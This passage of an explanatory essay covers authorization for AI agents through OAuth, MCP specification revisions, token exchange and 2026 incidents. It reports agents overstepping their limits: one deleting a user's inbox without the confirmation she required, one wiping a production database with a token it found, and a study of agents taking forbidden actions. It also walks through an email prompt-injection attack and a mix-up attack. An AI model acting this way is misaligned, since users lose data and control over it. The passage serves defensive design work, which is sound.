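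### Five dates for the cloud

| Event | Date for AWS |
|---|---|
| Launch | March 2006 |
| First mechanism | 2006 for lists on stored files; September 2010 for users with limited permissions |
| First major incident | June 2014, if Code Spaces counts; otherwise July 2019 |
| Shared specification | None in common use, although XACML and the RBAC standard existed before launch |
| Secure default | Partial: private buckets from 2006, Block Public Access in April 2023, MFA for all root users in June 2025 |

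IAM came almost four years before the Code Spaces attack and almost nine years before the Capital One announcement, so the choice of incident doesn't change the order. The stricter defaults came after both. Code Spaces is a borderline major incident because one company failed and an unknown number of its customers lost data. The exposure of voter records affected far more people, but nobody has documented any harm from it.

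## Authorization standards for AI agents

AWS designed its policies for programs that do a job their developers fixed in advance, such as making backups. An AI agent gets a goal instead, usually in ordinary language, and a language model chooses the steps while the agent runs.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent works as a loop. The agent sends the model the user's request and any other text it has gathered. The model picks a tool, such as a calendar or a search service. The agent calls that tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next tool. This continues until the task is finished. A tool may itself be another agent, with its own model and tools.

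This makes least privilege hard to apply. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish it when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". Jane's printing site needed only one photo, but an agent arranging a business trip for her might need her calendar, email, a booking site and a credit card, or only two of these, and she can't tell which beforehand. She can either approve too much access at the start or approve very little and be constantly interrupted by requests for more.

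### Why a valid token isn't enough

Suppose Jane asks an agent to summarise her unread email and answer any meeting requests:

1. She approves the agent in her browser, and her mail service gives it a token with permission to read and send mail.
2. The agent fetches her unread messages and passes their text to the model.
3. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling AI assistants to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address before doing anything else.
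4. The model treats that sentence as part of its task and chooses to send an email.
5. The agent makes the request with Jane's token. The mail service finds that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers sending mail, so it sends the bank statement to the stranger.

Nobody stole the token, and every check worked. The token proves that Jane let this agent send email, but not that she wanted this email sent. Tying the token to a key wouldn't have helped, because the agent that made the request held the key.

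Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection in 2022. An attacker puts text in material that an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The attack works because the model receives Jane's request and the stranger's message as one stretch of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts she authorized.

The agent is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The compiler was easier to repair because programmers could find where it used the wrong authority and change the code. A language model's choices come from its training, so no single line of code contains the mistake.

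One partial defence is to keep the token away from the model. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to an agent's credentials, so that an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them. Kenton Varda, an engineer quoted by Willison (2025), also wanted the agent's "harness", the ordinary software around the model, to hold the key. This protects the token from theft but doesn't prevent step 5, because the harness attaches the token to whatever request the model makes.

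Another defence is to ask Jane before any sensitive action. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, to get her approval separately, for example through a notification on her phone. They don't accept a click on the agent's own "Allow" button as authorization. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns of consent fatigue, much like the prompt fatigue of Android users who stopped reading permission lists. An agent may ask for approval far more often than those users installed apps.

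### The Model Context Protocol before and after OAuth

Most of the public work on agents' permissions has involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Without a common protocol, a developer who wanted an assistant to use a calendar and a database had to write a separate connection for each, much as web developers had to support six token schemes in 2007. The calendar's owner can now run an MCP server that describes the calendar's tools in a standard format, and any agent with an MCP client can use them.

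Within a year, the protocol's maintainers were calling it the "de-facto standard" in Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025). By July 2026, its software development kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users.

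The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specified how to call a tool but had no authorization framework. The protocol's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists the first such framework, based on OAuth 2.1, under 26 March 2025, four months after MCP's release. OAuth 2.1 was still a draft at the time. The framework was optional and applied only to servers that clients reached over the web.

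Within days, Aaron Parecki, the historian and editor of OAuth, pointed out in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (2025) that MCP's text and diagrams showed the MCP server handling authorization itself. OAuth separates the authorization server from the resource server, which holds the data and checks the tokens. Under MCP's design, a company that wanted to offer its calendar to agents would seem to need a second login system, when it could have used its existing one.

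The 18 June 2025 revision of the MCP specification adopted Parecki's correction. It made the MCP server an OAuth resource server and gave clients a standard way to find out which authorization server issues its tokens. Parecki (2025) said the change made the rules more compatible with existing OAuth systems, and thanked nine other people for the discussions that led to it.

The June revision also dealt with malicious servers. Suppose Jane's agent uses her company's calendar server and a weather server run by a stranger. The weather server could direct the agent to her company's authorization server for a token, receive that token with the agent's next request, and use it to read her calendar. Under the new rules, the agent has to name the server it wants a token for. Here it would name the weather server, so the token would be valid only for that server, and the calendar server should reject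 it.

MCP servers must check that each token was issued for them, and they must not forward a client's token to another service, a practice known as token passthrough. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that this protection works only if the authorization server supports the feature. The Model Context Protocol changelog for June 2025 says the protection was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens, but doesn't mention any case of this happening.

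### Clients that nobody has registered

OAuth's designers expected a developer to register an application with each service before anyone used it. Varda pointed out that this doesn't suit agents, because the MCP servers an agent will connect to aren't known in advance. MCP had therefore relied on dynamic client registration, an OAuth extension that lets an application register itself. Varda said "practically nobody" had implemented it before MCP.

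The revision of 25 November 2025 introduced an alternative in which an application publishes a short description of itself at a web address, and that address becomes its identifier. An authorization server that has never dealt with the application can fetch the description and read the application's name and the addresses to which the server may send users back. Parecki (2025), who co-wrote the OAuth draft behind this method, called it one of the two changes in the revision that excited him most. The method also helps a little against the attack that André DeMarre described in 2011, in which an application calls itself "Google, Inc." The application can still choose a misleading name, but its identifier shows which domain it came from.

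The same revision let a server ask for additional scopes when an agent needed them, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). An agent could start with permission to read Jane's calendar and wait until she wanted to move a meeting before asking for permission to change it. Android had made a similar change in 2015.

The next revision came out on 28 July 2026. Most of it made MCP servers easier to run on a large scale, but it also tightened the authorization rules. The most important of these changes addresses the mix-up attack, which works like this:

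1. Jane's agent wants to use a malicious MCP server, and the attacker also controls the authorization server for it.
2. The agent sends Jane's browser to the attacker's authorization server, which quietly redirects her to her company's.
3. She recognises the company's page and approves. Her browser returns to the agent with an authorization code from the company.
4. The agent still believes it is dealing with the attacker's server, so it sends the company's code there to exchange it for a token.

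Under the July rules, an authorization server should include its own identity when it returns a code. Before sending the code anywhere, the agent must check that this identity matches the server it meant to use. In the example the two don't match, so the agent stops. Under a related rule, clients must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

The IETF's security advice for OAuth covered mix-up attacks in January 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release candidate (2026), these attacks are more common when one client connects to many servers, as MCP clients do. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists the parties that may be involved: a user, a host program, several clients and servers, several authorization servers, and the databases and other services behind them.

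The maintainers also had practical reasons. When announcing the final version, Model Context Protocol (2026) said that developers spent most of their integration time on authorization. For example, some authorization servers had treated desktop programs as websites and rejected them, so clients now have to state which kind of program they are. The maintainers named no incident as a reason for any of the July changes. They also deprecated dynamic client registration only sixteen months after MCP's first authorization rules, but it will keep working for at least a year.

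A new specification doesn't update the servers that people already run. Dhamsania (2026) warned in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not meet the newer rules. Similarly, when Amazon changed its defaults, the buckets that customers had already created kept their old settings.

In August 2026, MCP's two lead maintainers acknowledged a larger limitation in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). MCP's authorization was "built around a person approving access in a browser", but more and more agents run in the cloud while their user is away. The maintainers wanted to give these agents their own identities and make DPoP, OAuth's method for tying a token to a key, widespread. According to the Model Context Protocol's roadmap page, existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". Almost two years after its launch,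 MCP still had no written rules for agents that work unattended.

### A token that names both Jane and her agent

An agent that logs in with Jane's password, or presents a token that names only her, is impersonating her. If it deletes a month of appointments, her company's records will list Jane as the person who deleted them.

OAuth's token exchange extension, RFC 8693, offers delegation as an alternative. An application presents one token and receives another that suits its purpose better. Suppose Jane's assistant needs to read her calendar:

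1. The assistant sends the authorization server two tokens. The first, called the subject token, represents Jane. The second, called the actor token, represents the assistant.
2. It asks for a new token that works only at the calendar and only for reading.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Jane.
4. If so, it issues a signed token, which the assistant presents to the calendar.

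The main contents of the new token look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "calendar",
  "scope": "read",
  "sub": "jane",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The first field gives the audience, the service that should accept the token. "Scope" limits what the assistant may do there. "Sub", for subject, identifies the person whose authority is being used, and "act" identifies the actor using it. The calendar can now record that the assistant acted for Jane, and it can give them different permissions, for example by letting Jane delete appointments but refusing the same request from her assistant.

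If the assistant sends only Jane's token in step 1, the new token will typically name only Jane, and the result is impersonation. RFC 8693 permits this too, so token exchange doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell an agent from its user.

Kasselman and colleagues identify the user and the agent in fields that ordinary OAuth tokens already have. The user goes in the "sub" field and the agent in the application identifier field. They use token exchange only later, when a tool that has received a request needs a token for another service.

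Neither form of token would have prevented the theft of Jane's bank statement. Her mail service would have accurately recorded that the agent sent the message on her behalf, which would help people work out what had happened.

### When agent A calls B, and B calls C

Suppose Jane asks agent A to arrange a trip. A passes the hotel to agent B, which specialises in bookings, and B asks agent C to make the payment. RFC 8693 can represent this by putting one actor inside another. B exchanges the token it got from A for one that it can present to C:

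```
{
  "aud": "agent-c",
  "scope": "pay",
  "sub": "jane",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

C can see that B is making the request on Jane's behalf and that A was involved earlier. But under RFC 8693, C must consider only Jane and B when it decides whether to allow the payment, and A's name is there for information only. If Jane's company lets B spend money but doesn't let A, A can still get a payment made by asking B, which makes B a confused deputy. Every token is valid, and the standard gives C no basis for refusing.

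RFC 8693 also does not require authority to shrink each time one agent delegates to another. An agent that takes on part of another agent's task should be able to do less than that agent, but each authorization server decides whether a new token is narrower than the old one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, lists the lack of a clear way to narrow authority as one of the main open problems with chains of agents. MCP's maintainers also aim to narrow authority when agents create sub-agents.

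The chain gets harder to manage when A, B and C belong to different companies. The authorization server that protects C has to decide whether to trust a statement from the authorization server at Jane's company. Kasselman and colleagues recommend an unfinished OAuth extension in which the agent gets a signed grant from the server at Jane's company and presents it to the server that protects C. A mistake by any company in the chain can then affect the others.

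If Jane later withdraws A's access, the tokens that B and C hold don't automatically stop working. Companies can subscribe to a service that notifies them of such changes. Kasselman and colleagues require companies that get a notice to enforce it "without undue delay", but don't require any company to subscribe. They rely partly on short-lived credentials, which limit how long a forgotten token can be misused.

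The hardest question is how C can verify what Jane asked for. A genuine token with the right names and scope doesn't show whether she wanted to spend $200 or $2,000. A proposed OAuth extension called transaction tokens could record details such as the amount so that nobody can change them later. However, these tokens are meant for programs inside one service, so B would have to exchange one for an ordinary token to call C.

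A transaction token also protects an amount only after somebody has decided it. Kasselman and colleagues call the user's goal the agent's "mission", and expect a planning step to turn it into a list of the access the agent needs. Their draft does not cover how that step works, but a model could misunderstand the user or follow a stranger's instructions during it.

In all of these examples, one person is in charge. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that a team may share an agent in a chat channel where each member has different permissions. The agent might summarise a document for the whole channel when only one member has the right to read it. OAuth's designers built it for individual users, and no widely used protocol covers a shared agent.

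### Papers, drafts and a meeting

The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for logging in across websites, released its white paper on 7 October 2025. The paper was meant to start work on the problem and contains no specification for developers to follow. In a later reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that people expected identity systems that were still maturing to provide detailed control over agents.

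NIST published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026. It proposes that NIST's cybersecurity centre show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents, but it is mostly questions for the public, such as how to handle delegation, how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The first phase excludes agents from outside a company, which leaves out many chains like the one from A to C.

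The August post drew on the replies. NIST complained that people were sharing their own passwords with agents, and that developers were giving agents permanent keys because this was the fastest way to get them running. It concluded that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", an idea close to Saltzer's. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October. NIST has not yet produced a standard or finished guideline from this project.

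The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest in the IETF's formal process. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a program running on a server. Each agent gets a unique identifier and short-lived credentials, and the system that issues them first checks where and how the agent is running. AWS roles had worked similarly for rented machines since 2012. By September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group, which develops identities for workloads that move between systems, had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal.

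*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) soon adapted the Kasselman framework for companies that host many agents for each customer. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) had already applied the group's methods to agents in February. Two unrelated drafts are both called AAuth, so developers have to check which one a product supports. Jonathan Rosenberg's draft extends OAuth 2.1, while the other is a new protocol by Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0. Both began as individual submissions, which anyone may send to the IETF.

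In November 2026 the IETF held a "birds of a feather" session in San Francisco to discuss whether to start a working group on auditing what AI agents do. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of what a group should cover. Speakers presented cases involving home users, companies that set up cloud services, and recordings of speech and text. The agenda also distinguished logging from auditing. Each of three companies in a chain can keep its own log, but an auditor would have to combine all three logs to find out how a person's money was spent.

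| Text | Date | Formal status | Authors' employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | October 2025 | White paper | Several; published by the OpenID Foundation |
| Booth and colleagues | February 2026 | Concept paper, initial public draft | NIST |
| Ni and Liu | February 2026 | Individual Internet-Draft | Huawei |
| Kasselman and colleagues | July 2026 | Internet-Draft, since adopted by WIMSE | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta |
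| Carleton | August 2026 | Individual Internet-Draft | Anthropic |
| Booth, on design tenets | October 2026 | Blog post | NIST |

MCP's own specification is further along than any of these, because developers already use it. But it comes from an open-source project rather than a recognised standards body, so it remains a de facto standard.

The reasons these documents give are mostly anticipated risks and wasted effort. Booth and colleagues name no incident. Kasselman and colleagues worry that developers working in isolation are reinventing existing methods and producing systems that won't work together. NIST's August post comes closest to citing past harm. It says that stolen and misused long-lived tokens have caused "numerous, substantial security incidents over the years", but doesn't name any, although the theft of Drift's tokens a year earlier would have been an obvious example. None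 of the three meets the test for a response to a particular incident.

### Old standards or new protocols

Most of these proposals would adapt OAuth and other existing standards. Parecki (2026) argued for this approach in *Evolution, not Revolution*, a talk to MCP developers in April 2026, and reminded them of the password sharing that OAuth was meant to end. He argued that "we cannot design away the fundamental relationships standards protect" (Parecki's summary of the talk), though he admitted that the impulse to start again for AI agents was strong. When Jane's agent uses her calendar, Jane is still the user, the agent is the client and the calendar is the resource, and access still requires proof that she agreed.

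Attacks on existing standards have also been known for years, so MCP's maintainers could take the defence against mix-up attacks from an OAuth document instead of discovering the problem in their own protocol. Some old standards have hardly been used. Microsoft points out that the industry had standards for exchanging connection details automatically as early as 2008, but that administrators usually copied the details by hand. Agents connect to too many services for manual copying, so companies now have a reason to use these standards.

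Other proposals would add a new layer or start over. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft from the company CyberSecAI, proposes "Agent Passports", a signature on every MCP message, and tool descriptions signed by the servers that provide them. OAuth has no equivalent of signed tool descriptions, which would help an agent notice if someone had altered a description to include a malicious instruction. In April 2026 a W3C community group heard a presentation on MCP-I, another framework for agents' identity and delegation. The minutes of that meeting also record that the group had banned bots from its mailing list after one acted there without authorization.

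In the public comments below NIST's August post, a commenter from the company Hushmesh objected that anyone who trusts an agent also has to trust the organisation that runs it, including its staff, keys and servers, and that these risks add up across a chain of agents. Hushmesh wants a new architecture that would let outsiders verify them. Another commenter objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

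Both sides have a commercial interest, since Okta and Ping Identity make identity systems that use OAuth and several of the critics offer their own replacements. The case for adapting OAuth is stronger on identity and delegation, because a new protocol would still need to identify the user and the agent, limit the token, and notify other systems when someone revokes it. The second commenter's objection applies equally to the new proposals. If Jane's agent had carried an Agent Passport and signed its request to send her bank statement, that signature would have been valid too.

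## Incidents involving AI agents' access

An AI agent can cause harm by using its access to do something its user told it not to do, or by finding and using a credential that nobody meant it to have. An outsider can also exploit the agent's access. All three happened publicly in 2026, affecting one person's inbox in February, a small company's database in April and a cryptocurrency exchange in October.

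### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is a director at Meta who researches how to keep advanced AI safe and make it do what people want. In February 2026 she let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages without asking her, and Fortune (2026) quoted her post about watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it remotely. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the case to 23 February, and a headline there quotes her as saying she had to run to her Mac mini.

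The number of lost messages is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental monitor of AI incidents, says hundreds were lost, but an AI system wrote that summary.

Yue suspected that her main inbox was too big for the agent. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent adds to that text as it works. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes compaction, in which the software compresses earlier text when a long session fills the space. If the compressed version leaves out the instruction to ask first, the model chooses its next action without it. Another user suggested that Yue had also told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find but might have missed something.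 Compaction is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

Whatever the cause, Yue's rule was only a sentence in the text that the model received, so the mail service did not enforce it. A token that allowed reading but not deleting would have prevented the harm, because the service would have refused every deletion, whether or not the model still had her instruction. The agent could still have given her a list of messages to delete, and she could have deleted them herself.

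That would have been less convenient, and people use agents largely to avoid such work. A compromise is to have software outside the model hold each deletion until the user approves it, so compaction can't affect the rule. Yue's loss was small and affected one person, so it falls well short of a major incident.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Yue's case closely resembles the invented one that opens *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina. A woman called Emily asks an agent to suggest work emails she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted several messages. The study argues that the agent failed even though none of the messages mattered, because Emily asked for suggestions and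 didn't authorize any deletions.

Researchers collected 44 documented cases, from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers, in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions went beyond the instruction. They turned the cases into tasks that an agent could carry out in a simulated environment, then made 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286.

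In one task, a user wants to know why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum, but hasn't authorized it to post there. In one run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

The simulated environment didn't block the forbidden actions, because the researchers wanted to know what agents would do when nothing stopped them. The agents could also ask a simulated user for advice. This user rejected any proposal that exceeded the agents' limits, but never volunteered what those limits were.

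Zhang and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, or about 1,300, the agent exceeded its authority, meaning it took at least one action listed as forbidden for that task.

| Comparison | Share of runs that exceeded authority |
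|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of the 24 combinations | 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 26.6% (GLM 5.3) |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions | 23.5% and 17.6% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful and not | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

The comparison of ordinary pressure with malicious instructions, based on 87 matched pairs of tasks, produced the most surprising result, since much of the work on agents' security is about prompt injection. But the malicious instructions came from a fixed set, and a determined attacker could keep trying new ones. The difference between harmful and harmless actions, based on 91 pairs, could easily be due to chance.

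Agents took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. The harness also made a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

Agents that consulted the user did better, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the improvement, because some tasks may make the limits more obvious, which could lead an agent both to ask and to stay within them.

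Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built their tasks from known failures and put the agents under pressure, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so they would have missed any others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, whereas Yue's trouble seems to have come from a long session.

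Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. A person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with 97 of its judgements about authority. Two annotators reviewed 35 of the tasks and found nearly all well designed. Errors in judging are probably small compared with the uncertainty about how well the tasks represent ordinary use.

The study deliberately left out ordinary access controls, so it can't show how many of these actions they would have stopped. Some would have been easy to block. In one run, the user asked for a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace in the home directory and read a private finance file. Unix permissions could have prevented this if the agent had run under its own user ID, as each Android app does.

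Asking the user for permission also works only if the user answers well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved an agent's actions as they came up, relied on an automatic mode, or wrote a permission policy in advance. When a prompt showed them an action that went beyond the task, people in the first group approved it 40% of the time, compared with 46% for those using the automatic mode and 67% for those who had written policies.

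Among the first 94 participants, the policies also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval, though only 16 of them had written a policy. A user who has written one may assume that any action that still reaches an approval prompt is safe. Android users likewise accepted permissions without taking them in, but these participants were approving specific actions and still allowed many bad ones.

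### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live records, along with the backups. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

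The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

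Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services with Railway's command-line tool. But the token allowed every operation available through Railway's interface, including deleting live data. He writes that Railway didn't warn him of this when he created the token, and that its customers had been asking for tokens with narrower scopes for years. He also writes that "every token is effectively root", referring to the Unix superuser.

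The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it said it had broken, which he calls a confession. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not match what led to the action. One of the listed rules also covered only destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it didn't strictly apply to a database.

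Crane knew why he had created the token, so identifying it doesn't depend on the chatbot's explanation. The AI Incident Database also describes the token as broadly scoped. But Crane had a motive to blame his suppliers, because his own company had left a working token where the agent could read it.

On Saturday, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. The disruption was serious for those companies, but it was temporary and affected the customers of one small business, so this is at most a borderline major incident.

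A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request regardless of why the agent made it. AWS had let customers restrict a program's keys in this way since 2010, but by Crane's account, Railway didn't offer such restrictions.

PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping the token out of the agent's reach or by storing a recent backup with another company. Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data and said in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. Code Spaces had lost its backups in a similar way in 2014.

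Crane concluded that a model's instructions can't be the only safeguard, and that services must enforce limits through tokens and confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself. A confirmation step would probably have helped, but a narrower token would have been more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the confirmation prompt carefully.

The day before the deletion, Railway promoted an MCP server that let agents manage its customers' systems. Crane objected that the server relied on the same unrestricted tokens. MCP's rules on scopes only help if the service behind the server offers narrow scopes.

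In mid-2026 there were also cases in which AI laboratories' own agents reached systems outside those they were supposed to use.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Unlike Yue's lost messages and the PocketOS deletion, this is plainly a major incident, but it is less clear how far an AI agent's access was responsible.

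Binance published its first detailed report on 3 November. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers spent five months gaining access to employees' computers. On 20 October, they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to carry out the theft.

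Richard Teng, one of Binance's two chief executives, said that the heist was "not a single mistake or a single breach". Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) also quotes him as listing "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods, which could suggest that they used their own AI.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He considered the rest of the attack conventional, including an overly broad deployment permission, and said none of it had required a model. He thought this was the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what intruders can do with a company's own AI tools. Segal sells a security product and wasn't part of the investigation, but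 his reading fits Binance's account of 20 October.

In late November, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026), Binance's other chief executive, He Yi, said that the company had loosened some employees' access during its push to adopt AI and would now tighten it. That report doesn't connect the looser access to the theft. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that cites Yahoo Finance, reports her as saying that the theft may have been linked to overly broad access rights that Binance granted while introducing internal AI tools. It adds that the technical cause was still unsettled on 29 November.

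The company's report and He Yi's remarks are compatible. The report describes what the attackers used, and her remarks suggest why it may have been so useful to them. Neither establishes what the AI tool could do. The tool was a confused deputy if it had more access than the employee whose computer the attackers controlled. If it had only the employee's access, it may have saved the attackers time without giving them any access they didn't already have.

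This uncertainty makes it unclear whether an available control would have prevented the theft. Limiting the tool to its user's permissions or fewer might have kept the attackers from reaching the wallet developers. But the attackers had had access to employees' computers for months and, by Segal's account, benefited from a broad permission unrelated to AI, so they might have found another way. The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025 showed that attackers can do great damage with stolen credentials alone.

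Revoking authorizations faster would have reduced the loss. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that suspending withdrawals didn't stop every unauthorized transfer, and that Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking authorizations while the theft was under way. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Procedures prepared and tested beforehand could have shortened the theft, but they couldn't have prevented all of the loss, because the thieves emptied five wallets of more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes.

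Binance and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by 3 November, less than half the total. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and stopped withdrawals for almost two days.

### Changes after the incidents

Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by changing its product. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says the company reported recovering the data and adding a patch that delays deletions. The patch protects customers even if they never ask for it. The delay gives someone time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't limit what a token can do.

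Binance's changes apply only to Binance. The company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). It also promised more spending on AI systems that detect attacks, a fund for security research and joint work with AI companies. He Yi later planned to limit employees to the information their jobs require, which is least privilege, and to hire three outside security companies for audits. The company also tested its staff with simulated attacks and warned the seven people who failed that they could lose their jobs if they failed again.

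No specification appears to have changed because of any of the three cases. NIST's concept paper came out before all of them. MCP's July revision came after Yue's loss and the PocketOS deletion, but its maintainers named neither as a reason. The Binance theft is too recent to have led to much, since drafting a standard usually takes months or years.

No new law seems to have resulted either. The US Justice Department has sued to confiscate more than $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency after the Binance theft, but such a lawsuit uses existing powers and sets no rule for how companies give AI tools access.

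EconoTimes reports that a "zero-trust" framework, which keeps departments separate, had guided Binance's security standards since a breach in 2019. Binance still loosened some permissions when it wanted employees to adopt AI quickly.
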